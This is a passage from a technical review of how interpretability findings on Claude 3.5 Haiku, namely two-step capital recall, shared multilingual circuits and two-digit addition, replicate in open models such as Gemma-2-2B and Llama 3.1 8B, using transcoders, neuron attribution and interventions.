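GPT-5 mini found a group of features for the intermediate state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs. Patel and colleagues checked the other three by hand and found that two contained such features, which GPT-5 mini had failed to group, and one had none. By this count, the intermediate step appears in 99 of the 100 graphs.

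That number could be somewhat too high. GPT-5 mini had the original question and Gemma's three most likely answers while grouping the features, so it could infer which state to look for, although it was instructed to take group names only from the feature descriptions. The interventions provide a separate check. Setting the intermediate group to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling it raised that probability, both for questions Gemma had answered correctly and for those it had got wrong.

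These changes are much milder than the −4 and 10 of the Dallas swap, so they are better evidence that the model normally uses the intermediate step. They are weaker evidence in another way, because they only make the right answer more or less likely and don't replace it with a predicted alternative. The result for wrong answers suggests that at least some of Gemma's mistakes happen when it has identified the state or country but doesn't use it strongly enough to get the capital.

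### Swapping all fifty states

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026), the revised version of the probe-prompting study, has the largest set of swaps. Birardi and Paulo used the CLT with 2.5 million features. They call the model Gemma-2-2B in most of the paper but refer to the instruction-tuned version in the limitations section.

Probe prompting labels a feature by measuring its activation on a few related sentences. For the Dallas prompt, these included "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and "The capital city of Texas is Austin". A feature that peaks on "Texas" whenever the word appears goes into the Texas group. On the original prompt, one layer-20 feature had an activation of 3.6 on "is" and looked like a detector for that word. On the probe sentences, it also fired on "the" and "as", always shortly before "capital", and its activation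 reached 63. The procedure therefore labels it "say capital".

The Dallas graph had 1,182 features, and the procedure put 458 of them into eight groups: capital, state, Texas, Dallas, Austin, and three that promote the words "capital", "Texas" and "Austin". These groups carried 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output, compared with 30% for the hand-labelled graph on Neuronpedia. Much of that gain presumably comes from including over twenty times as many features.

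Birardi and Paulo then picked one city for each of the 50 states and tried every ordered pair of states, for a total of 50 × 49 = 2,450 swaps. In each swap, they multiplied the source features by −2 and added the target features at 20 times their original strength. They let attention respond to the change, which makes the test harder than freezing it would. They also ran each swap with random features from outside the labelled groups, matched in number and layer.

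The swaps worked in 72.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for features chosen by their influence in the graph, without regard to meaning. So the labels matter, and a large disturbance alone is not enough to produce the target capital.

But 72.8% isn't the rate at which swapping the *state* changes the answer. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features, searched over strengths if those failed, and counted the pair if anything worked. Many of the combinations include features for the target capital. Adding features that promote "Sacramento" and getting "Sacramento" says little about whether the model derives capitals from states. The rates for each combination at the default strength are more useful:

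| Features swapped | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| City only | 8.3% |
| State only | 24.1% |
| Capital only | 19.8% |
| State and capital | 43.6% |
| State and city | 15.8% |
| Capital and city | 15.9% |
| All three | 31.5% |

The closest match to Anthropic's experiment is the state-only swap, which worked about a quarter of the time. This probably understates how often it could work, because a strength of 20 was usually too high. In the search over strengths, the successful values clustered around 2.4 and 6.9. Some targets also failed with almost every source, including Nevada, Maine and Alaska, whose capitals Gemma rarely ranks first even without intervention.

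On the other hand, the criterion for success is generous. A swap counts as a success if the first token of the target capital appears anywhere in the text the model generates. For Saint Paul, that token is just "St".

The low rate for cities is a bit surprising. If Gemma strictly inferred the state from the city and then the capital from the state, replacing the Dallas features with Oakland ones should change both. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the city features mostly encode what the model is reading rather than what it should say next. The word "Dallas", which is still in the prompt, may also keep activating Texas through routes that the labelled features don't cover.

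The study includes three other kinds of two-step question. In the table, the "intermediate only" column uses the default strength. The last two columns give the best result after trying different strengths, and the labelled features were also tried in different combinations.

| Question | Pairs | Intermediate step | Intermediate only | Best labelled result | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
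| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | State | 24.1% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book in which a character appears | 90 | Book | 63.3% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | Company | 9.1% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a painting | 90 | Painter | 1.1% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Books give the clearest support for a two-step path. In nearly two thirds of cases, swapping only the features for the book, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, changed which author the model named. For paintings, swapping the features for the painter had almost no effect.

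This doesn't mean that Gemma takes a shortcut for paintings, because the groups of features may not match their labels. In one failed swap from Windows to Oculus, the features labelled as the company made the model output "Rift", the product's name, instead of "Palmer", the founder's first name. Birardi and Paulo say they can't tell whether the failures come from their labelling, the graphs or the transcoder. The 2,450 swaps for states also start from just 50 prompts, so the number is less impressive than it looks.

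### Tracing neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

All the evidence from Gemma depends on transcoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), at Stanford University and the AI research lab Transluce, looked for the same circuit without transcoders. They used the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model about three times the size of Gemma-2-2B. Their graphs contain no error nodes because the method doesn't approximate the MLP layers.

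Their method, RelP, scores a neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it:

$$\text{RelP}_v(x) = v(x)\,\frac{\partial m(x)}{\partial v(x)}$$

Here $v(x)$ is the activation of neuron $v$ on prompt $x$, and $m(x)$ is the sum of the five highest logits. As in Anthropic's method, they compute the gradient with attention patterns and normalisation frozen. They also freeze the nonlinear part of each neuron, which leaves the product of two linear projections of its input, "gate" and "up". Doubling the input would quadruple this product, so multiplying the input by the gradient gives twice the true output. They therefore halve the gradient at each product so that the scores add up to the right total.

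The method was first checked on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". Keeping about 200 neurons active and fixing the rest at their average values preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, roughly as much as keeping the same number of sparse autoencoder features. The comparison didn't include transcoders, so it doesn't show that neurons are as good as the features in the Gemma graphs.

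Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions about capitals in the style of the Dallas one. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total logit value. From these they picked 23 with especially clear descriptions, which had been generated automatically in earlier work. The 23 neurons fell into the same six groups as in Haiku: capital, state, Dallas, Texas (only two neurons), "say a capital" and "say Austin".

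Some neurons fit their groups imperfectly. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron promotes words ending in "un". The researchers also chose the 23 neurons by hand, knowing what Anthropic had found, so the match with Haiku's six groups is weaker evidence than if an automatic procedure had chosen the neurons.

The interventions are more convincing. The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4, and every group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the two Texas neurons, for example, made Llama name the capitals of other states, as suppressing the Dallas features had in Haiku.

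They then tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group, in layer 23, on all 50 questions. By varying its activation between zero and twice the normal level, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This suggests that Llama usually has the state available by the time it answers, which memorising city–capital pairs would not require. It doesn't prove that Llama derived the capital from the state, because the question contains the word "state" and the model might have identified Texas and remembered Austin separately.

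### How firmly the case replicates

Two-step recall reaches the causal grade in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The graphs for Gemma cover 100 questions, and nearly all show the intermediate step. Anthropic's exact swap worked on the Dallas prompt in the hand-labelled Gemma experiment, and a state-only version worked in about a quarter of 2,450 automated attempts. In Llama, suppressing Texas had the predicted effect on one question, while the 50-question test covered the later step of naming a capital. This evidence is broader than what Anthropic published for Haiku, which consists of the Dallas prompt and a handful of swaps.

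None of these experiments measures how much of the answer comes through the intermediate step and how much through the shortcut. US state capitals are also among the most frequently repeated facts in training data, so the model may be unusually likely both to have learned each step well and to have memorised the combination.

Research on a wider range of facts suggests that shortcuts are common. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes earlier work in which models formed a hidden representation of the intermediate entity when they reasoned step by step, but not on questions that allowed a shortcut. Removing the shortcuts cut performance by nearly a factor of three. A model that clearly represents Texas as an intermediate step when asked about Dallas may therefore still be guessing from association on many other questions.

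*Layer-Order Inversion* reports that it is still unclear whether models break two-step questions into single steps or encode the combined relation directly. The paper traces whether and where intermediate entities emerge in a model's activations. However, finding an entity there doesn't show that the model uses it. Measuring how much an answer depends on the intermediate step would require setting the intermediate features to zero on many facts, some with a likely shortcut and some without, and comparing how far the correct answer falls in each group.

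## Shared circuits across languages

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a largely shared circuit to name the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, rather than a separate circuit for each language. Another part of the model determines which language it answers in. Open models also share many features between languages, including some models far smaller than Gemma-2-2B, but the evidence that they *use* these features the way Haiku does is weaker.

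### The opposite of "small" in Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced the prompt 'The opposite of "small" is "' and its French and Chinese translations. The three graphs have the same overall structure. Features for small size are active on "small", "petit" or "小", and features for antonyms are active at the end of the prompt. Together they activate features for largeness. Other features indicate the language, such as those that fire on an opening quotation mark in French text, and help select the English, French or Chinese word for "large".

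The groups the researchers labelled multilingual contain 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature can therefore be active in every language and still matter much more to the answer in one of them. Comparing an open model's pruned graphs in two languages will probably underestimate how many active features the two languages share.

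The graphs also miss a central step, because the method freezes attention and the antonym features seem to produce the concept of largeness by changing where attention heads attend. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a kind of counterexample to their own approach. The argument for a shared circuit therefore depends heavily on three experiments. In each, they replaced one part of the computation and left the rest alone.

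| Part replaced | Features removed and added | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym → synonym | Middle layers, end of prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Small size → heat | Early layers, on the word for "small" | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | One language → another | First few layers, end of prompt | The same answer in the new language |

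The features added in the first two experiments came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This is the best evidence that the circuit is shared, because features from an English prompt would be unlikely to produce a French synonym if French had its own antonym circuit.

The operation swap needed unnaturally strong activation. The synonym features were set to six times their activation on their original prompt, though the answer changed at about four times in all three languages. A much higher threshold in Chinese would have suggested that the English features fitted the Chinese computation badly. The synonym features aren't just the antonym features with the sign reversed, because the two sets read positively correlated directions from the model.

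### Feature sharing in Haiku and a smaller model

To see whether sharing goes beyond a few short prompts, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each version they recorded every feature that fired anywhere in the text. They then measured the overlap at each layer. If $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the sets of features that fired in languages $A$ and $B$, the overlap is their "intersection over union":

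$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|F_A \cap F_B|}{|F_A \cup F_B|}$$

For example, if each version activates 100 features and 50 are common to both, the union has 150 features and the IoU is one third.

Some features fire on almost any text, so even unrelated paragraphs will share some. As a baseline, the researchers therefore computed the same measure for unrelated paragraphs in the same pair of languages. In both Haiku and the smaller model, features near the beginning and end of the network were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were shared more.

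Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model. The increase was largest for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. These increases are more informative than the one for English–French, because English and French share an alphabet and many word fragments, which could produce some overlap without any shared meaning.

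This comparison is the main evidence in the Haiku papers that larger models share more features between languages, but it covers only two models. Each model needs its own transcoder, and a transcoder that splits concepts more finely could split them by language and lower the overlap. The baseline corrects for features that fire on everything, but not for this difference between transcoders. The models may also have been trained on different amounts of French and Chinese.

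Another complication is that the IoU rises with the length of the text (Anthropic, *Circuits Updates*, 2025). The measure may be picking up noise, such as weak accidental activations or features that track position in the text, or the model may build a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text.

To distinguish these explanations, the researchers compared the first and last sentences of paired English and French paragraphs. Last sentences aren't longer on average, so noise alone should give both about the same overlap, but the last sentences overlapped more. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Both results fit the idea that features become more specific to the meaning as context accumulates, though Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates as preliminary. Overlap figures are therefore only comparable between models if the texts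 have the same length.

### Gemma-2-2B in French and Spanish

When it released the open tools, Anthropic said its fellows had already used them to study multilingual representations in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The joint report by Lindsey and colleagues includes a Gemma-2-2B graph for Anthropic's French prompt, 'Le contraire de "petit" est "', but does not discuss it. The test by Hanna and colleagues is better documented but uses a different task and language.

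Their prompt is "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), which Gemma completes with "baloncesto" ("basketball"). They traced it with Google DeepMind's per-layer transcoders and sorted the important features into four groups.

| Group | Active on the word | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Play | "juega", "al" | 6, 15, 16, 18 |
| Basketball | "Jordan", "al" | 1, 4, 7, 18, 21 |
| Sports | "al" | 19, 20, 21, 23 |
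| Spanish or non-English text | "al" | 17, 20 to 25 |

The graph separates what to say from which language to say it in, as in Haiku. But the 13 language features are all in late layers, whereas those that Lindsey and colleagues swapped in Haiku were in the first few. Haiku also has late language features, which promote a word in a particular language, and Gemma's 13 seem closer to those.

Hanna and colleagues tested the language group by setting its features to −2 times their original values at every position while Gemma wrote a continuation. Without the intervention, Gemma continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". With it, the continuation was "basket for the Boston Celtics". Jordan never played for the Celtics, but they are a basketball team, so the topic survived while the language changed. ("Basket" is also an informal Spanish name for the sport, so the switch to English only becomes clear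 at "for".)

This is causal evidence that Gemma represents the output language separately from the topic. Unlike Haiku's language swap, however, the experiment suppressed Spanish without adding another language, so it doesn't show that one can choose the new language. Such a test looks feasible because Neuronpedia lists a layer-24 feature from Gemma's transcoders that is automatically labelled "text in French".

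The experiment also doesn't test whether English and Spanish share features, because Gemma could produce this result with separate basketball features for each language. A test of sharing would check whether the same basketball features are active in both languages, or whether features from an English prompt work in the Spanish one.

### Models trained on different mixtures of languages

Only the companies that trained Gemma and Llama can vary how much English was in those models' training data. So for *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the training data, depending on the model, and the other four languages split the rest equally.

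They trained four models with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters on web text, and four with 4 layers and about 69 million parameters on simple translated stories. They trained another 12-layer model on equal parts of the other languages, with no English. They also examined Llama-3.2-1B, which let them check whether their findings held in a larger model they hadn't trained.

They traced these models with CLTs trained on equal amounts of each language. The balance matters because a transcoder trained mostly on English could learn fine-grained features for English and only coarse ones for Arabic, which would make the model look more English-centric than it is.

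For each feature $f$, the researchers calculated $p_l(f)$, the share of its activations that occur in language $l$. Their multilingual score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

A feature that fires only on Arabic scores 0, one that fires equally in two languages scores about 0.43, and one that fires equally in all five scores 1. When averaging over a layer, the researchers gave more weight to features that fire more often.

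In the 12-layer models, the average score is low in the early layers, rises in the middle and falls again towards the output, as in Haiku. This pattern appeared at every proportion of English, and also in Llama-3.2-1B. In the model trained without English, the score peaked in layers 5 and 6.

The 4-layer models had similar scores in every layer. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model has to reach some minimum size before the pattern appears. That is plausible, but the 4-layer models were also trained on different data, and four layers leave little room for an early, a middle and a late stage. Any such minimum is evidently below 178 million parameters, so the presence of shared features alone can't distinguish Haiku from the open models.

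A high score shows that a feature fires in several languages, but not that it represents the same meaning in each. For example, a feature for the beginning of a sentence would score well. The attribution graphs provide a partial check. On prompts such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", the middle layers contained groups of multilingual features, with more language-specific groups before and after them. Circuits for determiners (words like "the" and "a") were mostly specific to one language.

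Other work on grammar also suggests that languages share circuits. Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared English and Chinese on two tasks, in both multilingual and monolingual models, and found evidence of the same circuit for both languages. How much is shared may well depend on the kind of word a model has to produce.

#### Changing the output language

Harrasse and colleagues found that a few late features largely determine the output language. Each fires on 50% to 100% of the tokens in its language. These features detect the language from earlier features and from the words themselves.

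To test the late features, the researchers set those for one language to zero and added those for another, using activations from a translated prompt. Words in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but getting the right word usually required changing more features or searching for a suitable intervention strength. The paper's conclusion that such interventions "reliably" shift the output language is therefore fair only if a shift doesn't have to produce the correct translation.

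They also found early features that indicate the output language, like the ones swapped in Haiku, but only in certain contexts, such as after an opening quotation mark. Anthropic's antonym prompts all end with an opening quotation mark, so early language features may be easier to find there than in ordinary text. This could explain why Gemma's Spanish features were all late on a prompt without quotation marks.

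#### Why the models still do worse outside English

The models perform better in some languages than others, even when trained on equal amounts of each, which is surprising if they share circuits in their middle layers. To find out why, Harrasse and colleagues trained models further on Arabic, Chinese or German, updated the CLTs to match, and looked at which features had changed.

The largest changes were in the late layers, where features began promoting target-language words more strongly. The researchers also blame the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They had built it from equal amounts of text in all five languages, but it still broke many Arabic words into small fragments, and the model used its first few layers to reassemble them. So a small model can fail in Arabic even if it has a shared circuit for the task, because the circuit receives its input late or connects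 only weakly to the Arabic answer.

### Neutral or closer to English?

"The model thinks in English" can mean that the middle features represent English words, so the model translates a French prompt into English before working on it. It can also mean that the features represent meanings common to all languages but connect more strongly to English outputs.

The evidence from Haiku supports the weaker claim that the features are multilingual and English is the default output. Haiku's largeness features fire in English, French and Chinese, but they often have stronger direct effects on "large" or "big" than on the equivalent words in the other two languages. French and Chinese answers depend more on additional features that promote words in the answer's language. English quotation-mark features work partly by suppressing features that would push the answer away from English.

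The contribution of a shared feature to the logit of a word $w$ is

$$a\; d^{T} u_w$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation, $d$ is its decoder vector and $u_w$ is the vector with which the model scores $w$. The activation can be the same in French and English even if $d$ points more towards $u_{\text{large}}$ than towards $u_{\text{grand}}$. Suppose the shared feature adds 3 to "large" and 2 to "grand", while French features add another 2 to "grand". The model answers "grand", but if the French features are missing it answers "large".

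The same arithmetic could explain a result that people often cite as evidence for the stronger claim. As Harrasse and colleagues describe, earlier researchers converted a model's intermediate layers directly into words and found English words appearing before words of the target language. A shared feature that leans towards English outputs would produce this pattern in the middle layers, before the late language features take effect, even if the model had not translated anything.

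When Hanna and colleagues suppressed Gemma's Spanish features, the model switched to English, which also fits the idea of an English default. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because the suppressed group included features for non-English text in general. Pushing those to −2 times their normal value may have promoted English, rather than just removing Spanish and revealing an existing default. Setting the features to zero would be a cleaner test.

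Harrasse and colleagues trained a model that never saw English, and it still developed features shared across languages in its middle layers, so English isn't necessary for them. The experiment varied the training data but hardly varied the architecture, so the paper goes too far in calling sharing an architectural property.

English still has an effect when it is present in the training data. As its share grew, the overlap between other languages' features and English features rose from 77% to 84%. Dominant languages also had fewer of the late, frequently firing language features, both in the researchers' own models and in Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers take this as a sign that English is the default output and needs fewer features to select it.

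It remains unclear whether this default belongs to English or to whichever language dominates the training data. In the experiments by Harrasse and colleagues, English was the only language that dominated. A model trained on 90% Arabic data would help settle the question. If its shared features connected most strongly to Arabic words, and it fell back on Arabic when researchers suppressed its French features, the default would come from the training mixture, not from anything special about English.

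## Arithmetic

The evidence on addition in open models differs in kind from the evidence on capitals and languages, because there appears to be no published attribution graph of a sum in Gemma, Llama or Qwen3. Anthropic named multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations, but not arithmetic, as early uses of its open tools, and the joint report doesn't list addition among its findings on open models. Researchers have studied addition in these models with other methods, and some describe it as rotation around circles, which sounds very different from the circuit Anthropic found in Haiku.

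### Adding 36 and 59 in Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's answer to the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To see what each feature responds to, they ran the prompt with every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activation at "=" on a 100 × 100 grid. A feature for a particular sum appears as a diagonal line, because 35+60 and 37+58 give the same sum as 36+59. A feature for a pair of last digits appears as regularly spaced dots.

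The graph has two main paths, shown here from input to output:

| Step | Size of the sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| One number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Both numbers | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The same reasoning gives the right answer for any sum if the estimate is off by less than 5. Haiku does this through features on each path that raise the logits of all the numbers they fit, rather than by applying a rule. Both paths raise the logit of 95. A third path, of intermediate precision, also contributes.

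The features in the middle row are the lookup-table features. Ameisen and colleagues explain why some such step is necessary. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a weighted sum, so the contributions of the two numbers simply add up:

$$f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b) + c$$

It follows that

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A feature that reads directly from the two numbers adds a separate contribution from each, so it can't detect a sum in general. For example, a feature for "the sum is 5" needs a positive input for both 1+4 and 2+3. The inputs for 1+3 and 2+4 add up to the same total, so at least one of them is also positive, and the feature wrongly fires on it. Such a feature can detect a particular combination, such as 6 and 9, and later features can collect all the combinations that give the same result.

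The interventions mostly fit this picture. Setting the "ends in 6" features to the negative of their usual activation weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size path largely intact, and Haiku answered 98. The tens digit is correct, and the last digit is that of 9+9, as if the 9 had been added to itself. But suppressing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, where the same logic predicts 92, so this explanation is at best incomplete. Suppressing the lookup-table features for 6 and 9 spread the answer over a range of about five numbers.

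Lindsey and colleagues found that the same lookup-table feature, for numbers ending in 6 and 9, is also active outside explicit sums, such as in tables of astronomical measurements and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. In the citation, Haiku has to predict the year, which is 1995, the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described the method taught in school, with a carried 1, but the graph shows a different method.

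The 18-layer model answered 98.6% of the two-digit sums correctly, compared with 100% for Haiku. Its features are similar to Haiku's but less precise, which Ameisen and colleagues suggest may explain the difference. It also needed the prefix "calc:" to do well. The model has fewer layers than Gemma-2-2B, so a lack of depth alone shouldn't prevent Gemma from having a similar circuit.

### Whether "36" is one token or two

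Haiku's circuit suits a model that outputs "95" as a single token. Anthropic's models probably do this, since Ameisen and colleagues plot how strongly some features promote the token for each number from 0 to 999. The open families differ:

| Family | Tokens in "36" | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | One | *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) finds a single token for every integer from 0 to 1000 |
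| Gemma 2 | Two | *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) lists Gemma 2 9B as a single-digit model, and Gemma-2-2B presumably uses the same tokenizer |
| Qwen3 | Two | *The Shape of Addition* (2026) treats Qwen3-4B's answers as a series of single-digit tokens |

For the prompt "36+59=", the first answer token in Gemma and Qwen3 is "9", not "95". To get it, the model has to add 3, 5 and a carry of 1, because 6+9 is at least 10. The "5" comes one step later, when the text already reads "36+59=9". It depends only on the last digits, 6 and 9, and not on the size of the sum.

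Gemma could therefore have both halves of Haiku's circuit, but at different positions and in separate graphs. A graph for only the first token of the answer might show the size path, and perhaps a carry, but probably not "ends in 5" features. A rough estimate can be enough to get that first token right. For 36+59, an estimate of 92 gives the right tens digit, but for 36+54, an estimate that is also 3 too low gives 87 instead of 90, so the model has to get the carry exactly right.

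Tokenisation also changes the input. Gemma receives the 6 in "36" as a separate token and only has to track its place in the number. Llama has to extract the last digit from the single token "36", as Haiku apparently does. Llama is therefore the fairest comparison with Haiku, and a missing last-digit path in a Gemma graph would be weak evidence that Gemma is too small.

*Modular Arithmetic* reports separate pathways for different digit positions in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. It concentrates on the Llama and OLMo models because they receive each number as a single token, so any digit-by-digit processing has to come from the model itself. Separate treatment of digits is therefore not just a by-product of single-digit tokens. All four models answered at least 98.5% of the paper's addition problems correctly, so the behaviour clearly replicates at this size.

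### Last-digit neurons in Llama

The closest match to Haiku's circuit comes from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in which Arora and colleagues had also traced the Dallas question through neurons. They ran 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and calculated how much each neuron contributed to each answer. They then used AUROC to measure how well a neuron's contribution separated, for example, sums ending in 7 from all other sums. AUROC is the probability that the neuron contributes more to a random sum ending in 7 than to a random sum that doesn't. A neuron whose contribution doesn't separate the two groups scores 0.5, and one that separates them perfectly scores 1, or 0 if its contribution is always lower for sums ending in 7.

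For every last digit of the sum, the best neuron scored above 0.9, with the highest for sums ending in 1 scoring 0.999. The contributions of these neurons form clean diagonal lines when plotted on a grid like Anthropic's.

As a check, Arora and colleagues looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by other numbers. If the method tended to find patterns by chance, it should have found some for 3 or 7. It found none for either, but it found one neuron for odd and even sums and one for multiples of 5. Both 2 and 5 divide 10, so these neurons are useful for adding decimal numbers.

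Neurons for the tens digit were noisier, and the researchers suggest these neurons may estimate the size of the sum instead of computing the digit. This resembles Haiku, which computes the last digit exactly on one path and approximates the size of the sum on another.

Arora and colleagues don't report lookup-table neurons, but their search could hardly have found any. Ten combinations of last digits give a sum ending in 5. A neuron that fired exactly when the first number ended in 6 and the second in 9 would fire on only a tenth of those sums, for an AUROC of 0.55. If it also fired for the reverse order, it would score 0.6, but the researchers list only neurons that score at least 0.8 or at most 0.2. The search also relied on attribution scores, not interventions. It therefore replicates at most the end of the graph, where features represent the sum.

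For Qwen3 the evidence is more indirect. *The Shape of Addition* trained probes on Qwen3-4B, which are small networks trained to read a given quantity from a model's activations at one layer. The carry was hard to read in early layers and became much clearer at layer 24, where the raw sum also emerged. Among 705 errors at one digit position in ten-digit additions, 657 were off by exactly one, which is what a wrong carry would produce. That fits a model that writes its answer digit by digit. But probes show only that the information is present, and can't establish whether the model uses it.

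### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) started from how a model represents a number. In models including GPT-J, an older open model, they found that a few directions in the activations track the number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. In symbols, the activation for a number $n$ is roughly

$$h(n) = C\left(n,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{2},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{100}\right)^{T}$$

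where the dots stand for the same pair with 5 and with 10, and the matrix $C$ places these coordinates in the model's activations. The first coordinate grows steadily with $n$. Each cosine and sine pair goes round a circle, once every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. Moving along a line while going round a circle traces a helix, which gives the account its name.

The model can add two numbers by adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Their sum is 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180, the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4, and their sum of 342 degrees is the position of 95. Falling 11 degrees short on this circle would give 92 instead of 95, but the same error on the period-10 circle would be too small to change the digit. The period-100 circle therefore plays roughly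 the role of Haiku's size path, and the period-10 circle that of its last-digit path.

Nikankin and colleagues (2025) studied individual neurons in Llama and described its arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". Some neurons respond to one of the two numbers and others to the result, for instance when it falls within some range or leaves a particular remainder. Each neuron contributes only a weak rule, but together these rules favour the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues borrowed their grid plots from this work and consider their findings broadly consistent with it.

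Later work connects the circles to specific neurons. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied Llama-3.1-8B and found that it combines the two numbers in the MLP at layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. They trained probes to predict

$$\sin\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T} \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}$$

for many values of the period $T$, and could recover 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 reliably.

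Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, perform most of this computation. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, whereas zeroing all the other neurons in that layer's MLP left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into separate clusters, one for each period. A neuron in the period-10 cluster fires in a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, and it writes to the plane of the period-10 circle. A cluster's outputs, added together, point to the position of the sum on its circle.

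Llama uses the same neurons to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from this question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. Haiku similarly uses a lookup-table feature to work out the year of a journal volume, so both models seem to have general machinery for addition that they also use on problems that aren't written as sums.

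Sometimes the copied activations made Llama answer 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds in these calendar questions, because it never needs them. One would also expect this error from circles, because all six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

The researchers could also change an answer by moving the activations to another number's position on the circles, but only if they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the same work for general readers, acknowledges that the account is therefore incomplete.

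### Lookup tables or rotation?

In their joint report, Lindsey and colleagues use addition to illustrate how transcoders can "shatter" the geometry of a model's representations. The training objective doesn't reward a transcoder for keeping neighbouring numbers next to each other on a circle, so the transcoder can represent the circle as separate points, each with its own feature, and still reproduce the output well. They also point out that a graph of one prompt can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers, and that a circle becomes visible only when one compares many numbers.

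A test on GPT-2 Small gives this claim some support, because earlier researchers had already worked out the mechanism without transcoders. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, with a cut-off that depends on the starting year. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* traced the 1711 prompt with a CLT of about 590,000 features and measured what the important features promote for each possible starting year.

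Some of these features were much narrower than the neurons. One contributed only when the starting year was exactly 11, and another only for years from 6 to 14. Others promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use in this task. Together, the features resembled a table with special cases more than a smooth comparison. However, Goodfire chose them from the graph of a single prompt, which favours features specific to the year 11, so the transcoder may not have caused all of the narrowness. The researchers note that combining many prompts might give a cleaner picture.

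For addition there is a further reason to suspect the transcoder. The proof that a feature can't detect a sum in one step assumes that the feature applies a threshold to a weighted sum. Ameisen and colleagues take this to hold for neurons in their own models as well as for transcoder features. But neurons in Llama, Gemma and Qwen multiply their "gate" and "up" readings, and multiplication is what rotation requires:

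$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

If one reading depends on the first number and the other on the second, a few such neurons can compute the position of the sum directly, without a table. A transcoder trained on the same layer can't copy this because the proof still applies to its features, so it would have to approximate the rotation with something like lookup-table features, even if Llama has none. Llama doesn't follow the formula exactly. On calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one number through each input, but on plain sums every neuron mixes the two numbers.

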